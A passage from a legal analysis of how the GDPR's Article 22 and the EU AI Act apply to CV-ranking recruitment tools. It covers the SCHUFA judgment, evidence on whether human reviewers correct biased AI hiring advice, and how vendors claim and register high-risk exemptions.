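A recruiter's careful review doesn't take the CV-ranking tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category, but it can determine whether Article 22(1) of the GDPR, one of that law's strictest rules, applies. As quoted in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

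Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. An employer therefore has a legal defence under this article if a recruiter makes the final decision in practice.

### What Article 22 restricts

The CJEU reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the rejected applicant never invokes it. Article 22(2) makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

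This human intervention comes after the decision. An employer that offers rejected applicants a review on request has provided a safeguard, but the original rejection was still automated. The rejection falls outside Article 22 only if a person is involved before the employer makes the decision.

Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. Europe's data protection authorities, in their 2018 joint guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), also count decisions that deny someone a job opportunity among those that may be significant enough for Article 22. Failing to get an interview should usually qualify, because it ends the application.

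WP251 also contains an example that may help employers. A business receives tens of thousands of applications for one position, and the authorities accept that it may need fully automated software to sift out irrelevant ones before it can offer anyone a contract. But they add that automation isn't necessary if the business could use an effective and less intrusive method. For 500 applications, having a recruiter read them is such a method, since it takes about 25 hours. An employer could argue that this is too much work for one vacancy, and the authorities don't say how many applications make automation necessary.

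### What counts as meaningful involvement

Another example in WP251 is almost exactly the situation that vendors have in mind. Software produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. The authorities conclude that this decision is not based solely on automated processing.

The authorities say, however, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employer can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If its staff routinely apply the software's results and have no actual influence on the outcome, the decisions still count as solely automated. The authorities also expect the employer's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

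The recruiter who opens 50 CVs and turns down 40 probably meets these conditions for those 50 applicants, because she has read their files and can depart from the ranking. She has considered no data on the other 450. She could have opened any of their CVs, but the authorities want the reviewer to consider the data, and merely being able to do so is hardly enough.

When the employer chose to stop after 50 files, she was deciding how much to read, not judging any particular applicant. That choice therefore wouldn't support an argument that she made a human decision about the 450.

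### Why this defence doesn't carry over to the AI Act

The final-decision argument and the defence under Article 22 of the GDPR both rest on the claim that a rule doesn't apply because a person decides. But Article 22 concerns how an organisation reached a particular decision, while the AI Act's classification rule concerns what a product is for. To work out its position under Article 22, an employer must look at what its recruiters do, and the result may differ between two vacancies filled with the same software.

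The two laws also differ in their consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits a practice unless an exception applies, so it makes sense to limit it to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. High-risk status under the AI Act only imposes conditions on a system, including human oversight, so it does not need that limit.

Article 26(10) of the AI Act, on police use of biometric searches, has nearly the same "solely" wording as the GDPR, but the word doesn't appear in point 4(a) of Annex III or in Article 6(3). A vendor who argues that a human final decision is enough to take a tool out of the high-risk category is in effect adding "solely" to those two provisions.

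Whether vendors took the argument from data protection law is harder to establish. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance company's blog post about the GDPR, observes that employers rarely call their tools solely automated and prefer phrases like "decision support" or "human in the loop". These phrases are natural answers to Article 22. Some contributions to the AI Act debate also use criteria that would suit Article 22 better. For example, Ropes & Gray's emphasis on genuine oversight and ACT's request about human involvement are both close to WP251's standard of a reviewer who can change the decision. But these criteria could also have come from the AI Act's own phrase about material influence in Article 6(3).

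Advice about Article 22 of the GDPR can mislead an employer who applies it to the AI Act. Privacy Track warns employers that a supplier's claim that its product only "assists" doesn't settle the question, because "your deployment does". That is right for Article 22, but classification under the AI Act depends on the provider's intended purpose, not on one customer's deployment.

### The SCHUFA judgment

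*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculates scores to predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the others have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the CJEU calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the personal data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

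SCHUFA's last point is the final-decision argument applied to a different industry. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

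On 7 December 2023, the CJEU answered yes. It divided Article 22(1) into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the Court considered it broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. The score met this condition because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

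Because the Court treated the score itself as the decision, it didn't need to ask whether a bank employee had taken part in the refusal. The bank's actions mattered only for the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected the customer. The score could therefore remain within Article 22 even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not be subject to Article 22, and OQ could not demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from it under Article 15(1)(h). The bank might owe her that information, but it generally wouldn't have it. The Court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision.

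The CJEU didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German provision on scoring authorised the scores under Article 22(2)(b) and whether the scoring met the GDPR's other requirements. The CJEU took the banks' reliance on scores from the Wiesbaden court's own findings and didn't list it among the points to verify, although MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* says the German court still had to establish whether the scores had played a determining role. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, rightly emphasises that the score counts as a decision because of a "factual finding" about the banks.

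### What the judgment implies for rankings

A suitability score works much like a credit score, in that software predicts something about a person and somebody else uses the prediction to decide whether to deal with them. Law firms soon read the judgment as going beyond credit agencies. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes it as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate "a score or probability value", and Law360 titled its article *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If an employer draws strongly on a CV score, calculating that score may therefore be an automated decision even though a recruiter chooses whom to invite.

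The Court relied on the finding that an insufficient score nearly always leads to a refusal. It didn't need to know how often a good score leads to a loan. The recruiter does turn down 80% of the applicants in the top 50, which shows real independence from the tool, but only for the applicants she has read about. None of the 450 applicants below the top 50 gets an interview, so a low score is even more closely linked to refusal here than in the judgment.

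The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Reliance in "almost all cases" is enough, but less may be too. Agreement between the recruiter and the tool also doesn't necessarily show that she relied on it. If she reads all 500 files and chooses eight of the tool's top ten, she may have followed the ranking or picked out the same strong CVs on her own.

Unlike a credit score, a ranking depends on who else applies. Someone in 60th place for one vacancy could be 20th for another with the same CV. The Court's broad concept of a decision probably covers rankings, but the Court ruled only on a probability value. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gives some support for this reading in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The DSA is the EU's law on online platforms.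 The Board writes that showing a user specific content through a recommender system might be an Article 22 decision, notably where the consequences can be serious. The comparison isn't exact, because a platform ranks content for the person affected, while the CV tool ranks the people affected for someone else.

It is also unclear when the vendor would be responsible. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". A firm that scores candidates for its own purposes and sells the results to many employers would be in a similar position, but a vendor that only runs software on an employer's instructions probably wouldn't be. In that case the employer is responsible for both the score and the final choice, and applicants can ask it about both. The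 gap that worried the Court is then much smaller, and a court might simply examine whether the employer's reviewers were meaningfully involved.

An employer is safest if it satisfies both WP251 and the judgment. A recruiter who opens every file but almost always follows the score might appear to meet the authorities' conditions, yet her employer would still draw strongly on the score.

The judgment may also influence how courts read the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, since the CJEU refused to treat a score as merely preparatory. But the court was interpreting a different law, and its reasoning depended on how banks used the scores. A vendor could object that the Commission excludes evidence of how users treat a system's output when it decides whether the system is on the Annex III list.

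### The CV tool under both laws

The table applies both laws to two ways of using the same tool. In the first, a recruiter reads all 500 CVs and treats the score as one factor among several. In the second, a manager invites the top 10 without opening any files.

| | Careful review of all 500 | Rubber-stamping the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply, because a person with the power to disagree has assessed every applicant | Very likely applies, so the employer needs an exception to reject the other 490 this way |
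| AI Act, Article 6 | High-risk, because ranking applicants is a listed use and the tool profiles them | High-risk for the same reasons |

In the running example, the recruiter's decisions on the 50 applicants whose CVs she read are probably outside Article 22, but the rejections of the 450 whose CVs she did not read probably fall under it. Reading the remaining CVs could solve the employer's problem under Article 22.

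Even with careful review, the employer still has other duties under the GDPR. The authorities explain in WP251 that the employer must make clear to applicants that it profiles them and bases a decision on the profile, whether or not Article 22 applies. Applicants can also ask to see the profile and to have the data behind it corrected.

Conversely, an employer using a tool that complies with the AI Act does not necessarily satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. However good the provider's override function is, the decisions are still automated under the GDPR if the manager never uses it and invites the top 10 candidates every time.

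### The proposed amendment to Article 22

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR included changes to Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, regarded them as weakening a key safeguard. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* found that the changes to the article's "architecture" appeared to have been dropped from a draft compromise in the Council. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also reports that the proposal to weaken the article is "no longer present".

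The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). EDRi was commenting on a much earlier draft, so its comments may not reflect the Council's final position on Article 22, which is in the October text. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. If that position prevails, changes to the GDPR won't narrow the AI Act's profiling rule.

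Parliament had not yet adopted a position in late October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), and negotiations between the institutions can't begin until it does. The current Article 22 applies in the meantime. If the final law made automated decisions easier to justify, it would relax the employer's duties under the GDPR, but recruitment would stay in Annex III.

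### Coordinated enforcement in 2027

Employers may have to defend their use of screening tools under Article 22 before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB announced that its sixth coordinated enforcement action would concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI-driven decisions. The action will focus on automated candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. The Board plans to launch it during 2027, and national authorities can choose whether to take part.

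The right of access could especially help the applicant in 430th place, who may not know that a ranking exists. If Article 22 covers her rejection, she can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. An employer that has always described its process as human would then have to explain who assessed her application.

The authorities haven't settled their common method, and Privacy Track expects the consequences to vary by country, from fact-finding to formal investigations. It advises examining what reviewers do in practice, including how often they depart from the recommendation and whether they have the time and authority to disagree. It also warns about software that "merely hides low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view", since this can settle the outcome without anyone issuing a rejection. The employer in the example would therefore need to record how often the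 recruiter opens a file from below the top 50, as well as override rates within the top 50.

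## What the human overseer must do, and whether reviewers correct AI advice

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns what a reviewer is able to do, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what the reviewer actually does. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in certain powers for the people who oversee it. The employer must then find those people and enable them to use the powers. Research on whether reviewers actually correct bad AI advice is mixed.

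### The overseer's powers under Article 14

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults (point a)
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output (point b)
- interpret the output correctly (point c)
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output (point d)
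- intervene in its operation or stop it (point e)

A stop button matters for a machine that could hurt someone. For a CV-ranking tool, points (b) and (d) matter most.

Point (b), which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in full, singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons" as ones whose output people may rely on too much. The legislators therefore had advisory tools in mind when they wrote Article 14. This weakens any defence of the ranking tool that rests on the argument that the article is aimed at systems that act by themselves while a person watches.

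The provider's duty is modest. It has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a "possible tendency" toward automation bias, and a vendor might try to do that with a page in the manual. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns the article into more demanding questions for recruitment tools about which design choices reduce automation bias, whether the interface supports oversight, and how the system logs overrides. Another question is whether overseers can change outputs outside predefined exceptional cases, for example by "manually correcting parsing errors or adjusting rankings".

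If a recruiter using the CV tool can reject anyone near the top of the list but can't move the applicant in 430th place up, she can override only half of what the tool does. Logging her overrides is also awkward, because she can ignore the list's order without entering anything in the system. The log would have to record which files she opened.

### What the employer owes the overseer and the applicant

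Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that "nobody says who exactly the person is". Under the Act, the employer has to choose that person. But the Act sets no minimum time per file and no limit on workload. An employer could appoint a senior recruiter with full authority to disagree and then give her 500 CVs and one hour. "Support" ought to include enough time, though Article 26(2) doesn't mention time.

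Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives under Article 26(7). Applicants aren't workers yet, so employers must inform them under Article 26(11), which covers systems that make or help make decisions about people. Under Recital 93, the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

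Article 86 gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An honest explanation to the applicant in 430th place would be that the software ranked them there and nobody opened their file.

The right to an explanation is less certain for an applicant in 12th place whose CV the recruiter read and rejected. The employer could argue that the recruiter based the rejection on their own reading, not on the tool's output. If that argument succeeds, employers will have to give fewer explanations when their recruiters decide more independently, which is probably sensible as long as the independence is real.

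Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR gives people information about the logic behind solely automated decisions, so Article 86 is likely to be most useful to people whose cases a human helped decide.

### Whether the Act bans fully automated hiring

The Act does not ban hiring decisions made without a human. The European Commission explains in paragraph 68 of the draft guidelines that classifying systems as high-risk "does not mean that their use is prohibited", and Article 26(11) expressly covers systems that make decisions. In Article 14(5), the legislators required a person to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but they wrote no similar requirement for recruitment.

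McClune correctly writes that the Act requires "a human who can override the system". A person can have that power over software that processes every case on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, gives a hiring example in which software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit and "fully automates the applicant evaluation". The framework treats this as a system that people can oversee, with unfair discrimination as the main risk to look for.

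Article 14 still makes some kinds of automation hard to defend. Suppose the CV tool sends 490 rejections the moment the deadline passes. An overseer could reverse one later, but this would do little for the applicant if the employer had already filled the job. A vendor of such a tool should probably build in a delay so that someone can intervene in time. The stricter limit on fully automated hiring comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

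### "Proper human review" is a stricter standard

The AI Act's classification rules require a more thorough review for one kind of exempt tool than Article 14 does for high-risk ones. The exemption for software that compares finished assessments with earlier ones requires "proper human review" before anyone changes an assessment because of the software's output, and the European Commission wants that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" (paragraph 102).

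| | Proper human review, Article 6(3)(c) | Human oversight, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Exempt software that compares finished assessments with earlier ones | High-risk systems |
| What the person must do | Review the case before changing the earlier assessment | Be able to understand, question and override the output |
| Has a person assessed the case before? | Yes | Not necessarily |

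The difference makes sense because an exempt tool is not subject to the rules on data quality, testing and documentation, so more depends on the human review. The standard is also close to the one data protection authorities apply under the GDPR.

Condition (c) doesn't cover a tool that scores applicants before anyone has assessed them, so a vendor can't claim this exemption by arguing that its customers' recruiters review the results thoroughly.

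### Whether advice changes what people choose

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Two experiments have compared the choices people make with and without AI advice.

The larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay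 back. The professionals earned more if the people they picked had done well.

Participants knew six things about each applicant: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. 460 participants decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the two advised groups which model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

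The professionals didn't follow the advice much. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take advice from software "algorithm aversion" and say they did not find automation bias.

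Yet the advice changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. A small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the bias over thousands of choices, even among people who mostly decided for themselves.

The Commission's summaries of the experiment stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both are correct, but quoting only the first gives the wrong idea of the AI's influence on overseers.

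In the other experiment, reviewers followed the advice closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a participant who avoided him had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The first round had no AI advice. In later rounds, simulated AI recommendations favoured one group mildly or strongly, or favoured neither.

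For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Simulated advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Mild preference for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strong preference for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Mild preference for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
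| Strong preference for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the software's bias was mild, participants' choices matched its choices almost exactly. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, where the probability was 41% without advice. Strong bias in one direction raised it to 85%, and strong bias in the other lowered it to 14%.

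The experiment's design made it easy to accept the software's advice. Wilson and colleagues had matched the four qualified candidates for quality, so participants could save time by accepting the recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept an obviously bad recommendation. Only some of the participants had hired or managed anyone, and none was deciding about a real job.

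It is hard to say why the professionals in Europe resisted the advice and the Americans didn't. The professionals had money at stake, information about the model's possible bias, and no matched candidates to choose between. Neither experiment varied all three, so any of them could be the reason. The European study also used simple statistical models from 2023, and people may trust current software more. In both experiments, though, biased advice shifted people's choices in the direction of the bias.

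### What happens in working offices

Data from real use don't rely on artificial tasks, but they make causes harder to establish. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the training and other help they could get. The algorithm was a fixed scoring formula, so it probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act. But as in the arrangement vendors describe, the software recommended a profile and a caseworker made the final decision.

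The caseworkers rarely corrected the software's advice. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites an earlier study in which they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a lower figure of just under 1 in 100, from what it calls early statistics. It explains that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Disagreeing was also more work, because caseworkers had to write a justification only when they departed from the software's advice.

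*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people rely on software and neglected the circumstances they work in. It finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all shaped the caseworkers' oversight. This suggests that the awareness of automation bias Article 14(4)(b) calls for is not enough, since it wouldn't have given a Polish caseworker more time or a more forgiving supervisor.

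The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could go through that list and then search the database, or only search. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters.

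Kaya and Bogers measured how likely a woman in the database was to be selected, compared with a man. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Who made the selection | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the list | 0.79 |
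| The same recruiters searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone those recruiters contacted, from the list and their own searches | 0.85 |

The recruiters improved on the software's list, and those who used both the list and their own searches had the most balanced results. Fairer selections did not draw fewer positive replies from candidates. A vendor can fairly cite this study as evidence that human involvement does some good.

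The paper has several weaknesses as evidence about oversight. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratio compares selected people with everyone in the database, not with everyone qualified for the job. Kaya works for Jobindex. The paper also gives the gap between the combined method and unaided recruiters as 0.063, although its averages differ by only 0.041; the larger figure is for the searches that followed the list.

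Unlike the recruiter with 500 CVs, the Danish recruiters also looked for people the software hadn't recommended, and their selections were most balanced when they did. When they chose only from the list, their selections were slightly less balanced than those of colleagues who had skipped it. The study therefore gives more support to an overseer who looks beyond the software's suggestions than to one who reads only the top 50.

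### What an override rate can and can't show

It is tempting to treat the Polish figure as proof that caseworkers deferred to the machine. But a low override rate has two possible explanations. Leaving aside people who change results they agree with, the rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer would disagree if she judged alone, multiplied by the share of those disagreements she acts on. Very different offices can end up with the same number:

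| Would disagree if judging alone | Acts on the disagreement | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of cases | Every time | 4% |
| 10% of cases | 40% of the time | 4% |
| 40% of cases | 10% of the time | 4% |

In the top row, the reviewer rarely disagrees with the software and corrects it whenever she does. In the bottom row, she lets the software's output stand in nine out of ten cases where she disagrees. An employer that reports only the 4% override rate hasn't shown which of these situations applies to it.

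Other evidence from Poland points towards the bottom of the table. AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, which is hard to reconcile with caseworkers agreeing with it 96% of the time. There is also little reason to think the software was accurate enough to need no correction. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, without any statistical analysis of what people needed.

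Even so, the override rate misses some of what the caseworkers did. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. These cases show up in the statistics as agreement with the computer.

For a ranked list, it isn't clear what to count as correcting the tool. The recruiter has only ten interviews to offer, so she must turn down 40 of the top 50 applicants whatever she thinks of the tool. A better measure is how many of her ten choices come from the tool's top ten. If her choices were unrelated to the order within the top 50, the average would be two. A count of eight would show a strong connection, but she might still have reached the same view from the CVs alone.

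To tell whether recruiters agree with the tool or defer to it, an employer needs to know how they judge candidates without seeing the ranking. It could give a recruiter 50 of the 500 CVs, chosen at random and without scores, and compare her judgement with the tool's. At three minutes per CV, that takes two and a half hours. The sample would include about 45 people from outside the top 50, whose CVs nobody would otherwise have read. The employer could also hide the scores from some recruiters at random, or plant a few known errors and see who finds them.

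A high override rate isn't a sign of good oversight either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly departed from the advice, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. That comparison may somewhat overstate the software's performance, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test it on. The result still shows why a regulator shouldn't reward employers simply because their staff disagree with the tool more often.

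### What helps reviewers disagree when they should

**Warnings** seem weak by themselves. The European professionals who had been warned that their model might discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Everyone who received the discriminatory model was warned, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning had some effect. Noticing the bias may work better than hearing about it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias themselves.

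Wilson and colleagues also tried a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which some employers use in bias training. When participants took it before screening CVs, they chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often. Although the overall effect was statistically significant, none of the individual comparisons was, so the test is promising but not an established remedy.

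There is better reason to think that time matters. At Jobindex, gender balance improved at each step, from the CVs recruiters glanced at to the ones they opened to the people they contacted. It also varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters have to work faster in busy periods. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation. If that holds elsewhere, an employer has more to gain from improving how its reviewers work than from looking for exceptionally independent ones.

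More accurate software doesn't always lead to better decisions. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 dissertation in which Dell'Acqua found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters in the study did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because they kept paying attention.

Professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they rarely get **feedback** on whether a decision was right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Feedback is especially hard to get in hiring because an employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the later job performance of the people hired as one of the outcomes in its example, but those figures can't show whether the tool regularly underrates good applicants.

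The most obvious safeguard is for the recruiter to judge first, writing down her own view before she sees the score. The score then can't shape that view, and the employer gets a record of every disagreement. None of these hiring studies tested this order of work. The Danish recruiters who used the software's list went through it before they searched, and their later searches were more balanced than those of colleagues who skipped it. This is a reason to test judging first before requiring it, though not strong evidence against it, because recruiters chose when to use the list. Judging first would also mean doing the 25 hours of reading that the tool was supposed to save.

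The easiest change for a vendor would be to ask reviewers for a brief reason whether they accept or reject the tool's result, either every time or in a random sample of both kinds of decision. Polish caseworkers had to justify only disagreement, so accepting the result was always quicker.

### What follows for tools that only advise

The test in Recital 53 is whether the software affects the outcome, and an experiment can check this directly by comparing decisions made with and without the software. In both experiments, the software affected the outcome even though people made every decision. The final-decision argument therefore depends on a false general claim, that a ranking has no material influence as long as a person makes the decision. A particular tool could still have no effect on a particular group of reviewers, but its vendor would need evidence for that.

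The Danish study doesn't support the premise. Recruiters corrected the software's list, but Kaya and Bogers also think that going through the list changed how recruiters searched afterwards. If they are right, the list still influenced the recruiters, though the effect was beneficial.

If reviewers often fail to correct bad advice, human oversight is a weak safeguard, which is a problem for the Act's supporters too. The researchers who ran the American experiment argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for a human in the loop "fall short". They don't want to remove people from hiring, and other sources give reasons to keep them. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Better together*, a legal article on the Act's oversight rules,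 links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias.

The criticism is a good reason not to rely on Article 14 alone, but high-risk status also brings duties that don't depend on an alert recruiter. The provider has to check its data for bias and test the system's accuracy before anyone uses it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the choice of model determined whether women were at a disadvantage, and the professionals' freedom to disagree did not prevent that disadvantage. This supports regulating the tool itself, even if it only gives advice.

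## How a provider claims the exemption and what happens if it is wrong

A vendor that considers its ranking tool exempt doesn't need anyone's approval to sell it. Article 6(4), on the European Commission's page, requires the vendor to document its assessment before the tool goes on the market, register the tool, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. If the claim is right, the other high-risk duties don't apply to the vendor or its customers, so employers don't have to assign an overseer or tell applicants about the tool under Article 26. A wrong claim takes those protections away from applicants who should have them.

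### The written assessment

Article 6(4) doesn't specify what the assessment must contain, but paragraph 115 of the European Commission's draft guidelines lists four items: the tool's intended purpose, why its use is listed in Annex III, which condition in Article 6(3) applies and why, and why the tool does not profile people. The vendor should keep the assessment in a form it can produce at any time.

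The second item requires the vendor to concede that its tool would be high-risk without the exemption. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool might write the following:

| Item | What the vendor writes | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended purpose | The tool scores each CV against the job description and lists all applicants from highest to lowest score. Recruiters use the list to choose which CVs to read. The tool rejects nobody. | Yes, if the sales material describes the tool in the same way |
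| 2. Why the use is listed | Employers use the tool to analyse job applications and evaluate candidates, which point 4(a) of Annex III covers. | Yes |
| 3. Condition for exemption | Condition (d). The ranking prepares the recruiter's own assessment, and she makes every decision. | No. The score is itself an evaluation, and no human assessment follows for the 450 applicants whose CVs she doesn't open |
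| 4. No profiling | The tool compares documents. It makes no decisions about people. | No. It evaluates people automatically from their personal data |

The assessment first fails at item 3, and it would still fail at item 4 if the vendor satisfied item 3. A vendor can save some work by answering item 4 first.

The vendor of the unranked CV database described earlier could use the same form. It would cite condition (a) under item 3 and explain under item 4 that the software copies jobs, dates and qualifications from each CV without adding scores, labels or inferred skills. An authority could check that explanation against the product.

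### Registration after the Digital Omnibus

Article 49(2) requires the provider of an exempt system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market (European Commission, *Article 49*). The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The Council and Parliament both restored it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the negotiations by the law firm A&O Shearman. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

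The final regulation keeps the duty to register. In recital 22, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave Articles 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged and delete points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, the list of information that providers of exempt systems must submit.

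The provider no longer has to summarise why the system is exempt (point 7) or list the member states where it is available (point 9). It must still give its own name, the system's name and intended purpose, and the condition it relies on. Anyone who looked up the CV tool would see that the vendor relies on condition (d), but not why the vendor thinks it applies.

Deleting the summary saves the vendor very little work, because the vendor still has to write down its reasons for the authorities. The public loses more, because a rejected applicant or a competitor could have compared a published summary with the vendor's website and noticed a contradiction. Most of the database is open to everyone, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which was written for a prototype.

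The same page is inconsistent about which systems must be registered. One answer limits registration to high-risk systems, while another correctly includes systems exempt under Article 6(3).

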